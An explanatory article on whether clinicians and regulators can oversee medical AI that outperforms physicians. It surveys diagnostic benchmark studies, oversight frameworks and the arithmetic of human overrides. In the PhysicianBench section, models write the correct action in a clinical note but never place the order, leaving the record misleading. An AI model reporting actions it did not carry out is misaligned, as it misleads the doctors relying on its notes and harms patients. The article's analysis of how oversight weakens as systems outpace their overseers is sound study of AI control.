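# Can Clinicians and Regulators Safely Oversee Superintelligent Medical Systems?

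## What are superintelligent medical systems, and what does overseeing them involve?

Medical superintelligence means an AI system that clearly exceeds the best human clinicians at most of the cognitive tasks of medicine, including diagnosing patients, choosing tests and treatments, and following cases as they change. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. Companies and researchers use the phrase for something they expect to build, and present systems already outscore physicians on some demanding tests. Overseeing such a system means keeping it safe, which is difficult because its medical knowledge may exceed that of the doctors, hospitals and public authorities overseeing it.

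A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty of oversight. A 74-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat that puts her at risk of a stroke, and three weeks ago she bled from a stomach ulcer. The hospital's AI system recommends restarting her blood thinner today. Her physician fears a second bleed and would wait another month. In the hospital's records of similar decisions, the system was right 90% of the time and physicians 80%.

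Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that there are only two treatment options, one of them right, and that the physician and the system make mistakes independently. If the physician is right for 80 percent of such patients and the system for 90 percent, they will disagree about 260 of every 1,000. The system is right about 180 of those and the physician about 80. If he overrules the system whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 90 percent to 80. If he never does, 80 patients get the wrong treatment when he would have chosen the right one. He can improve on the system only if he can tell the 80 cases from the 180, and his own conviction is a poor guide because he thought the system was wrong in all 260. In another 20 cases both make the same mistake, so there is no disagreement to alert anyone.

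### The systems and the phrase

Most of these systems rest on a large language model. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* explains that such a model learns the statistical patterns of language from trillions of words of text and answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in steps and check its work along the way.

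An AI agent is a program that gives a model a goal and tools, carries out the action the model chooses, feeds back the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. MIRA, an agent from TUD Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions, works inside a sealed, virtual health record. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, it can choose among more than 85,000 options across eleven tools. It takes a history, orders laboratory tests and scans, interprets the results and writes prescriptions. A second AI agent plays the patient, using the notes of a real emergency case, so no one takes the drugs MIRA prescribes.

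Microsoft popularized the phrase "medical superintelligence". On 30 June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) presented the company's Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO. An orchestrator is software that coordinates the work of one or more language models. MAI-DxO has a model simulate a panel of physicians that can ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, and that checks costs and its own reasoning before proceeding. The best version solved 85.5 percent of a set of difficult published cases, while 21 physicians working without colleagues or textbooks averaged 20 percent. The post uses the word "superintelligence" only in its title and does not define it. King and Nori made the narrower claim that the system's reasoning surpassed any individual physician's in many respects, and they added that it was a research demonstration not approved for clinical use.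 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, went further and spoke of "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence" (quoted from Wired in Becker's Hospital Review, *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*).

Microsoft still uses the phrase "medical superintelligence." Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) went online in October 2026, the same month a newer study of the orchestrator drew wide coverage. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that the orchestrator was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. Microsoft now wants to extend its work to treatment decisions and care coordination, according to a Polish report, *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (Spider's Web, 2026). In the same report, Suleyman promises that within a few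 years Microsoft will have something people could not distinguish from human ability. That would be parity with doctors, which is well short of superintelligence.

Others have adopted the term but changed its meaning. In August, Doximity, an American company that sells digital tools to doctors, published a definition by its chief AI researcher. *LLMs Alone Won't Bring Us Medical Superintelligence* (Mullie, 2026) defines it as a system that improves itself, preserves established knowledge such as dose calculations as it changes, and leaves physicians to decide what counts as improvement. The last condition makes oversight part of the definition, so a system that physicians could no longer control would not qualify, however skilled it was. Superintelligent systems would then be controllable by definition, whereas a definition based on skill alone leaves open whether people can control them.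 Reis-Filho and Chang, writing on Substack, use the related term "biomedical superintelligence" for a system that generates new biomedical knowledge, which concerns research more than patient care.

Some people also think the word "superintelligence" is inflated. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objects that the tasks Suleyman has in mind are mundane, such as filling in spreadsheets and looking things up, and that his medical example amounts to reading a patient's whole record and getting the diagnosis right most of the time. This is supposed to free doctors for patient care, which is already their main work. The objection has some force against the slogan but less against the worry about oversight, because a system that is usually right about diagnosis is already hard for a less accurate person to correct.

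Much of the confusion comes from treating separate achievements as the same. A narrow tool can beat specialists at one task and be useless at everything else. The established example is software that reads medical images, which Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, regards as AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, supported by randomized trials. A general model that beats physicians on tests, such as MAI-DxO, is far broader but so far has far less evidence from practice. According to Spider's Web, the newer study of MAI-DxO used written cases, left out interpreting medical images and monitoring patients long term, and compared the system only with individual doctors rather than teams.

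Test scores do not establish that a system is superior across real care, because that is a claim about what happens to patients. The physician Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the ..."*, points out that many of the studies measure separate steps, such as gathering information or choosing a test, and that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language-model tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the main clinical outcome. Better patient health does not establish superiority either. Where people wait months to see any doctor, a competent system might improve their health without exceeding the best clinicians at anything.

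### Skill, authority and reach

People who call a medical system powerful may mean that it is skilled, has authority to act, or reaches many patients. These qualities vary independently, and each requires different oversight.

The tests measure skill, which determines how hard it is to notice a mistake. Authority is what the people in charge allow the system to do. It might only advise, or it might order a blood test or write a prescription that a pharmacy will fill. *Large language medicine* (2026), a lead article in Frontiers in Science, describes a spectrum of roles from advisory through co-pilot to navigator, according to how independently the system operates. Autonomous clinical AI, at the most independent end, makes or carries out a clinical decision without a clinician's prior approval. High skill does not bring authority. MAI-DxO did very well on hard cases, but when Microsoft announced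 it, it could not order tests for real patients. A far less skilled program with permission to renew prescriptions on its own could hurt someone sooner.

Reach depends on how many people use a system and how much relies on the model beneath it. In 2025 King and Nori counted more than 50 million health-related sessions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, none of which needed a hospital's permission. A blind spot in a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many products run, can appear in all of those products at once, whereas a doctor's blind spot harms only some of her own patients. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that Microsoft tried its orchestrator with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and that it did best with two of OpenAI's. It also reports that much of the progress came from better underlying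 models, while the orchestration added a smaller gain. A hospital that bought such a product would therefore depend on a supplier with whom it might have no contract. If several hospitals bought competing products built on the same model, a second opinion from another hospital could contain the same error as the first.

### What an overseer does

Oversight here means being able to detect that a system is wrong or unsafe, and to correct, restrict or stop it in time. In the blood thinner case, the physician detects a possible error when the recommendation conflicts with what he knows about ulcers. He then has to judge whether the mistake is the system's or his own. If he decides it is the system's, he corrects it by changing the order. Stopping the system, for example by withdrawing it from all patients with a recent bleed, is a larger step that one physician seldom has the power to take.

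In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening. They write that intervening requires both the understanding to recognize that action is needed and the control to carry it out. A physician who has the authority to override a system but no way of knowing when to use it has only the control. The researchers warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

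They also grade what effective oversight may achieve. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the next, more demanding level, the person finds the system's errors while it appears to be working normally. The highest level is synergy, in which the person trusts the good outputs and corrects the bad ones so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The physician with 260 disagreements is attempting synergy. Taking over would require less judgment about the system, but he would still need to be able to treat the patient without it.

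Oversight also depends on the person's role. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each output before it takes effect, as when a physician signs a prescription the system has drafted. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone monitors it and can intervene. For example, it might adjust insulin doses overnight for forty patients while one nurse watches a screen. In-the-loop review gives the person a chance to catch every error, but it requires attention to every case, and the person may be paying little attention by the two-hundredth signature. On-the-loop monitoring takes less work, but it is effective only if the person can detect a fault while there is still time to act. A wrong dose of insulin may become apparent sooner than a wrong choice of cancer drug.

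### Who the overseers are

The treating clinician, the only overseer who sees the patient, can override individual decisions. In *Responsible AI in health care*, Gupta, a partner at the consulting firm Deloitte India, doubts that this authority is enough, since doctors may lack the time, information and technical expertise to find errors in an increasingly sophisticated system. An article in *Medical Economics* raises the possibility that physicians who oversee the AI could make care worse.

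The hospital has more ways to control the system. It decides whether to buy it, which patients it may be used on and who must sign off, and it can switch the system off at its own sites. It can also review many cases together. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital in which software flags possible brain bleeds on scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the system's performance. Someone can count strokes and bleeds over a year without knowing the right answer for any one patient. But the count takes time to build up, and it includes only strokes and bleeds that have already happened.

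A device regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, can demand evidence before a product goes on sale and, within its legal powers, act against an unsafe one nationwide. But it doesn't see individual patients, such as the woman with the ulcer. Licensing boards decide who may practise medicine and can restrict or withdraw a doctor's licence, so they usually influence software only indirectly, through the doctors who rely on it. An independent auditor with access to a system can test it, read its records and publish the findings, but usually can't stop its use. A court can order compensation after an injury, which can change how hospitals and manufacturers behave, but only if someone sues. It also relies on human experts to establish what good treatment would have been, and they may know less than the system did.

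Because these powers are scattered, many proposals for oversight try to connect them better. That would help with a system that fails visibly, but it would do less for the physician's original problem, which gets harder as the system improves. Suppose the next version is right 99 times in 100 while physicians stay at 80. The 99 is a projection, and no one has shown anything like it in real care. The physician would then disagree with the system on 206 of 1,000 patients and be right on 8 of those.

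Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. If the system diagnoses a rare infection that nobody had considered, a laboratory test may allow a doctor who could never have made the diagnosis to confirm it. No such test can show whether the woman should restart her blood thinner today or wait, because nobody will see what would have happened had she done the other. An overseer would have to know the right treatment in each case to find the 8 patients among the 206, and the 2 more about whom everyone agrees and is wrong, and an overseer who reliably knew that would not need the system.

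## How far does medical AI already exceed clinicians?

AI systems now outscore physicians on the same written medical cases, often by a wide margin. Most of the evidence comes from four studies. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) tested MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, on difficult published cases. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 models on six kinds of reasoning task, including second opinions on real emergency patients. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers et al., 2026) tested MIRA, an agent that works inside a virtual health record. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) tested AMIE, a Google system that talks with patients by text over several visits.

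In 2026 Science published the o1 study, and Nature published the studies of MIRA and AMIE. The table uses published scores. The scores for those three studies come from the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine.

| Study | Task | System | Physicians | System's score | Physicians' score | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | Diagnosing 304 hard published cases step by step | MAI-DxO with OpenAI's o3 | 21 generalists, on 56 of the cases | 85.5% | 19.9% | Physicians had no reference sources; no patient was healthy |
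| Brodeur and colleagues | Deciding what to do next in five written cases | OpenAI o1 series | Physicians from an earlier trial | 89% | 34% | Only five cases |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Naming the diagnosis at triage for 76 emergency patients | OpenAI o1 | Two attending physicians | 67.1% | 55.3% | Text records only, from one hospital |
| Ferber and colleagues | Diagnosing 311 emergency cases from hospital records | MIRA, with GPT-4o and o1-preview | Four board-certified physicians | 87.8% | 78.1% | Simulated patients; eight diseases |
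| Palepu and colleagues | Planning care at the first of three visits, 100 scenarios | AMIE, with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21 primary care physicians | 95% | 72% | Actors, in a text chat unfamiliar to physicians |

Most of these percentages are shares of cases diagnosed correctly, but the 89 percent is a share of the available points, and the 95 percent is the share of AMIE's plans that reviewers judged appropriate.

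### How the tests worked

Nori and colleagues built 304 interactive cases from the detailed accounts of puzzling patients that the New England Journal of Medicine publishes for teaching. The player, human or machine, first reads two or three sentences about a patient, such as a man in a hospital in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. The player can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model has the full case file and reveals only the findings the player requests. If the article reports no result for a test, the model generates a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that ordering the test was a mistake. Another model grades the final diagnosis against the published one.

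The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41 percent right. MAI-DxO reached its top score by running several simulated panels of doctors and combining their answers. In that setting, its tests would have cost an estimated $7,184 a case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. A cheaper setting still scored 79.9 percent for about $2,400. But OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6 percent with only a simple prompt, so most of the lead over the physicians came from the model rather than Microsoft's software, which mainly saved money on tests.

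Brodeur's emergency test comes closest to ordinary hospital work, because the researchers chose patients at random instead of picking hard cases. o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) listed likely diagnoses at triage, after the emergency doctor's first evaluation, and at admission, using the record available at each point. Two other physicians graded the lists and could seldom tell which ones came from a machine. o1's lead at triage was about nine patients out of 76. In the preprint, an earlier version with 79 patients, its lead over the better physician shrank from 11.4 percentage points at triage to 3.8 at admission, when everyone had more information.

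Some of the other o1 results are weaker than they look. On six diagnostic cases, the model scored 97 percent and physicians 74, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant in the preprint's analysis. o1-preview was also not significantly better than senior or junior doctors at listing the diagnoses too dangerous to miss. That skill may matter more at triage than naming the right disease. Brodeur and colleagues called the performance "superhuman" in the preprint's title, but the word does not appear in the title of the version in Science.

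Ferber and colleagues took their cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. MIRA questioned the simulated patient, ordered tests, chose a diagnosis and carried out a treatment plan. A diagnosis counted as right if it matched the one in the record. The Decoder reports that a separate group of junior and senior doctors scored 71.1 percent, and that MIRA's accuracy ranged from 72.4 percent for pneumonia to 98.6 percent for appendicitis. MIRA requested only 53.5 percent of the relevant procedures, though the physicians requested fewer, at 38.3 percent.

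MIRA's safety results were good. Specialists who did not know whether a recommendation came from MIRA or a person found no dangerous drug interactions and no wrong doses for patients with impaired kidneys. MIRA also identified every patient who needed to stay in hospital. But its developers acknowledged that it recommended care that departed from best practice for a small share of patients.

AMIE combines an agent that chats with the patient and another that searches medical guidelines, drafts four plans and merges them into one. Actors presented each scenario to both AMIE and a physician, in three text conversations at least a day apart. Palepu and colleagues concluded that AMIE's management reasoning was "non-inferior" overall, meaning not worse than the physicians' by more than a set margin. AMIE's tests and treatments were more precise, and its plans followed guidelines more closely.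 It also outscored the physicians on harder questions about medicines, although The Decoder notes that neither AMIE nor the physicians reached 75 percent even on the easier ones.

### Why the lead may be smaller in practice

None of the patients in the journal's cases is healthy or has a trivial complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that this kept them from measuring false positives, meaning diseases the system would diagnose in people who do not have them. Most people who see a doctor about a headache have nothing dangerous. A system that always pursued the rare explanation could do very well on the journal's cases and still send many of those people for unnecessary scans.

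In the o1 and MIRA tests, clinicians had also done much of the work beforehand by seeing the patient, deciding what to ask and writing the notes that the models reasoned from. MIRA's simulated patient could only repeat a history that a clinician had already taken, and MIRA's developers concede that real emergency patients may speak in a less orderly way. The physicians in these tests could not examine anyone, so they could not use a skill that the systems lack entirely.

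The physicians compared with AMIE were also at a disadvantage because they had to type to patients, which they do not normally do. Two earlier studies of Google's conversational systems have the same weakness. In one, the system put the right diagnosis first in 78 percent of scenarios, compared with 66 percent for physicians, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. In the other, where patients could also send skin photographs and heart tracings, the system had the right diagnosis among its top three in 80 percent of scenarios, compared with 68 percent for physicians. Doctors who could see and hear the patient might close these 12-point gaps, but nobody ran that comparison.

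The physicians who competed with MAI-DxO could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the published answers were online. In practice, a doctor with a puzzling case looks things up and consults colleagues. This difference probably explains part of the 66-point gap, but it can't explain the whole pattern across studies. Physicians in the five management cases could use the internet and UpToDate, a standard clinical reference, and still scored 34 percent.

 

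The choice of clinicians for comparison matters more than the tools they were given. Nori and colleagues recruited generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they ask whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. MIRA was tested on emergency care, but the clinicians it was compared with specialized in internal medicine, radiology, or blood diseases and cancer. They also worked in Germany, where emergency departments run differently. None of the four studies compared a system with leading specialists in the patient's disease, although medical superintelligence, as defined earlier, means exceeding the best clinicians.

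Memorized answers are a smaller worry. MIRA's records are public, so its developers can't rule out that the underlying models saw them in training. But Nori and colleagues held back 56 journal cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those 56 as on the older cases. Brodeur and colleagues also found no significant drop in performance on newer cases.

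The scoring may also favor machines. The Decoder quotes Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, as saying that many of AMIE's advantages lay in the precision and completeness of its plans rather than in clear differences of clinical correctness. AMIE can consult about six guidelines, typically 30 to 50 pages each, while the patient is still typing. A physician is unlikely to match it for completeness, but the fuller plan helps the patient only if the extra items matter.

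### What newer models change

The results may understate what current AI can do, because the models tested were old. MIRA runs on GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE runs on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models had overtaken all three by the time Nature published the results. Because peer review is slow, a medical AI study usually describes a system its developers would no longer choose.

Models have improved greatly between generations. On 70 of the journal's cases, GPT-4 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one 72.9 percent of the time and o1-preview 88.6 percent, according to Brodeur and colleagues. On the five management cases, GPT-4 scored 42 percent, little better than the physicians, while o1-preview scored 86 percent in the preprint. In 2024, researchers who built a simulated clinic called AgentClinic found that a model's diagnostic accuracy could fall to a tenth of its usual level when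 it had to question the patient instead of reading a prepared case. MAI-DxO and MIRA also have to gather information, and both outscored the physicians they were compared with. They use reasoning models, along with software that lets the models obtain missing information.

Newer models may not need that software. The Decoder reports that when Google's researchers moved AMIE's two-agent design from Gemini 1.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, its advantage over the plain model almost disappeared. General models such as GPT-5 also did about as well as the full AMIE system on the test of drug knowledge. A hospital that decides not to buy AMIE still can't control what its patients and doctors ask general chatbots that answer drug questions about as well.

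The ratio of AI accuracy to physician accuracy may shrink in future comparisons even if the systems keep improving. MAI-DxO was about four times as accurate as the physicians it was compared with, but no system can be four times as accurate once physicians get more than a quarter of the cases right. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how hard the cases are.

### Severe errors and unfinished tasks

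A high average score can hide dangerous mistakes. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined what could happen if someone simply followed a model's advice. They adapted 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for help. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A model could err by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a needed one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was.

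The revised version of the study, with tests up to June 2026, covers 20 leading models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. The clinical tools did best. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. A supervising doctor can see a wrong drug in a plan and question it, but a missing test is hard to notice because the plan can still look complete.

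Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of the cases, more than following the advice of any of the models. The automated marking was strict, and often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. Many of the AI systems outscored the generalist physicians who worked through these cases, so the results do not show that doctors are safer. But a system that beats generalists can still, in about one case in 35, make a recommendation or omission that could cause serious harm.

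Wu and colleagues also changed case details that should not have affected the advice, such as an irrelevant past illness. Every model then performed worse. An overseer who has checked a system on one case therefore can't assume that it will handle a similar patient equally well. Having one model review another's advice reduced errors in some arrangements, particularly when the models came from different companies, but only if the final reviewer was a strong model.

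Giving advice is also easier than carrying it out. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin et al., 2026) tested twelve models on 100 tasks based on similar consultations, this time inside a working health record system. A model might have to find a patient's test results, calculate her risk of a stroke, order the right drug and write up a plan. Tasks took an average of 27 actions. GPT-5.5, the best model, completed 46.3 percent of the tasks, but it completed only 28 percent of them on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7 percent, slightly ahead of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 at 29.3 percent.

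The models rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion. More often they were broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Sometimes a model wrote the correct action in its note but never placed the order, so a doctor who read only the note would think the patient was getting the treatment.

The low completion rate partly reflects the scoring, because a model must pass all of a task's checkpoints, of which there are about seven. If the checkpoints were independent, a model that passed 89 percent of them would complete only about 46 percent of the tasks. Liu and colleagues compare the models only with one another, so the result does not show that GPT-5.5 performs worse than a doctor. A busy doctor might miss some of the same items. But the result counts against letting such a system work unsupervised, because a patient needs the whole task done.

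### Better answers and better care

The head-to-head studies support only the claim that AI systems reason better than most generalists about cases someone has prepared for them. The Nature Medicine supplement likewise states that such findings "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care". It also lists nine benchmarks that cover much more than diagnosis, including reading chest X-rays, talking with patients, avoiding harm and working in health records. One of them, SCT-Bench, tests whether a model revises its answer appropriately when new and conflicting information arrives, and a system with top scores on multiple-choice questions may still do poorly on it.

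A convincing demonstration of medical superintelligence would have to hold across most of that range, because the term covers most of medicine's cognitive work. It would also have to compare the AI with stronger opponents than it has faced so far, using cardiologists for heart cases and oncologists for cancer cases. Even then, some researchers would not accept test scores as proof. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues argue that current benchmarks can't measure clinical ability, according to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*. Real cases require judgments that the tests leave out, and the tests draw on physicians' knowledge but neglect that of nurses and other staff.

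There is much less evidence from real patients. The Kenyan trial mentioned earlier found better documentation but no reduction in treatment failure. Google has since tested AMIE in a primary care clinic (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Patients chat with AMIE under supervision before an urgent care visit, and their doctor receives a summary and the transcript, then sees them as usual. This is a sensible way to begin, but because a doctor sees every patient, the study can't show whether AMIE alone would provide better care than a doctor.

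## Does a clinician's review make a stronger system safer?

A doctor who checks an AI system's advice will catch some of its mistakes but also reject some correct advice. As the system improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the doctor to catch and gives more correct advice that the doctor might reject. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who correct it will probably make care worse.

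Most of the medical profession takes the opposite view. The American College of Physicians wants AI limited to a supportive role. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted in his book *A Giant Leap* that physicians aided by AI will provide the best care, while AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors rank AI alone above physicians aided by AI for taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. They make an exception for radiology, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. Part of their claim is a forecast, since they expect autonomous systems to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

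Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* describes as an online company that treats patients with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. His father Vinod, a venture capitalist, has invested in Curai and OpenAI, Medical Economics reports. Both would gain if regulators and insurers accepted care that no doctor had approved. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow. The oncologist Vinay Prasad points out that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. His point criticizes JAMA more than it defends this essay, but readers can check the essay's argument themselves because it rests on arithmetic and published experiments.

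### When overriding helps

In an interview reported in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel argues that if a system is right 99.9 percent of the time, a doctor who changes its answer is more likely to be making a mistake than fixing one.

Whether he is right depends on four quantities. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, so that it is wrong for a share 1 − *a* of patients. The reviewer overrides a share *d* of those errors, and a share *c* of those overrides put the right answer in place of the wrong one. The reviewer also overrides a share *f* of the system's correct answers, and every one of those overrides does damage. Review therefore repairs (1 − *a*)*dc* of all cases and spoils *af* of them, which changes accuracy by

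(1 − *a*)*dc* − *af*.

Suppose a physician overrides half of the system's errors (*d* = 0.5), gets the answer right in four out of five of those cases (*c* = 0.8), and overrides one in 20 of the system's correct answers (*f* = 0.05). The table shows the results for systems of different accuracy.

| System's accuracy | Errors repaired per 1,000 patients | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 patients | Change in accuracy |
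|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 37.5 | +6.25 points |
| 92% | 32 | 46 | −1.4 points |
| 99% | 4 | 49.5 | −4.55 points |

The physician is equally skilled in every row. At that skill level, her review stops helping once the system is about 89 percent accurate. For her review to help a more accurate system, *f* must be smaller than *dc*(1 − *a*)/*a*. At 99 percent accuracy, she must wrongly override less than about 0.4 percent of the correct answers, or fewer than 4 of 990. At Emanuel's 99.9 percent, the limit is about one wrong override in 2,500 correct answers.

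By the same formula, the physician in the blood thinner case would break even only if he kept all 80 of his good overrides and gave up 100 of the 180 bad ones.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the reviewer's behavior stays fixed as the system improves. A physician who learns that a system is right 99 times in 100 may override it less often, which lowers *f*. But the errors that remain in a very good system are probably the difficult ones, so she may also catch fewer of them. Emanuel's conclusion holds only if bad overrides decline more slowly than good ones as the system improves.

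The essay cites algorithm aversion as a reason to expect that doctors will keep overriding. This is a tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Medical Economics reports that about 75 percent of studies on the subject found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The essay also warns that physicians' skills may decline as they rely on AI, which would reduce *d* and *c*.

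If a reviewer approves everything, both *d* and *f* are zero, so accuracy doesn't change. Such a review wastes time and may give the hospital false confidence. Review can make a strong system less accurate only when the doctor overrides it.

### Errors that matter more than others

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, though one may lead to an unnecessary blood test and another may kill the patient. A clinician's review can therefore lower the system's accuracy and still prevent the worst harm.

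Suppose that 10 of the 80 errors per 1,000 patients made by the system that is right 92 percent of the time are severe. The physician is good at spotting danger, so the 32 errors she corrects include 8 of the severe ones. She also changes 46 correct answers to wrong ones, and 2 of these new errors are severe. Total errors rise from 80 to 94, with minor errors rising from 70 to 90 and severe errors falling from 10 to 4. Most patients would accept 20 more minor errors to avoid 6 severe ones. On these figures, review is worth having if a severe error is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a minor one.

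A clinician's review reduces harm when the errors it corrects would do more total harm than the errors it introduces. For the physician in the table, the corrected errors must be on average about 1.4 times as harmful as the introduced ones when the system is 92 percent accurate, and about 12 times as harmful when it is 99 percent accurate. Such review could still be justified for a very accurate system if the system's rare errors were catastrophic.

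Physicians are probably not as good at finding severe errors as the example assumes. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to notice. A physician can also make a severe error by overriding the system. If the physician in the blood thinner case wrongly delays the drug by a month, the patient may have a stroke.

The formula also leaves out time. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomized trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it as usual. The program probably worked faster because it changed the dose more often than appointments allow, and it would have lost much of that advantage if a doctor had had to approve every change.

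### What happens when people and AI work together

The best-known medical evidence is already old. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Both groups could also use their usual references. The study included 50 physicians, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and each had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to epocrates, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

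Emanuel and his co-authors interpret this result as physicians making a better system perform worse. But the trial gave the physicians a chatbot to consult rather than a finished answer to approve or reject. Some may have asked it poor questions, and others may have ignored good replies. Since either problem could have contributed to the 16-point gap, we can't tell from it how often physicians overrode correct advice.

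Research outside medicine gives the essay better support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between groups in standard deviations. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). It beat both when people were better than AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

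Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and others in which people using an AI did worse than the AI alone at one task but better at another. The AI was 73 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 percent for people alone and 69 percent for people with the AI's help. At identifying birds, the AI was again 73 percent accurate, but people alone reached 81 percent and people with its help reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, a physician would be less able to judge a system's advice once the system became better than she is at the task.

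Across all the experiments, however, people with AI did considerably better than people without it (*g* = 0.64). A clinic that can only choose between a doctor alone and a doctor with AI should therefore usually choose the doctor with AI. The loss that Emanuel and his co-authors describe matters only where someone is willing to let the AI act alone.

The experiments behind these averages also varied a lot. The participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors, and none of the experiments is more recent than June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the work in advance and gave the AI the parts it did best, and those showed a small gain that was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore mainly covers systems in which a person can veto the machine. Hospitals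 often use that arrangement, but other ways of dividing the work remain largely untested.

Tasks that involve producing something, such as a text or an image, had better results than tasks that involve choosing between options. A recent medical example is *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care at a single hospital. Health professionals rated an estimated 85.4 percent of physician-revised AI drafts highly for medical validity, compared with 64.6 percent of texts by physicians alone and 53.3 percent of texts by AI alone. This doesn't contradict the JAMA argument, because the AI alone was no better than the physicians alone.

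*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, challenges the pessimistic reading of these experiments. It re-analyzed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argues that their designs paid too little attention to human learning. A reviewer who never finds out which of her overrides were right can't reduce the bad ones, so an experiment without that feedback may measure *f* at its worst. But many physicians also lack such feedback, because they often don't learn how their patients fared.

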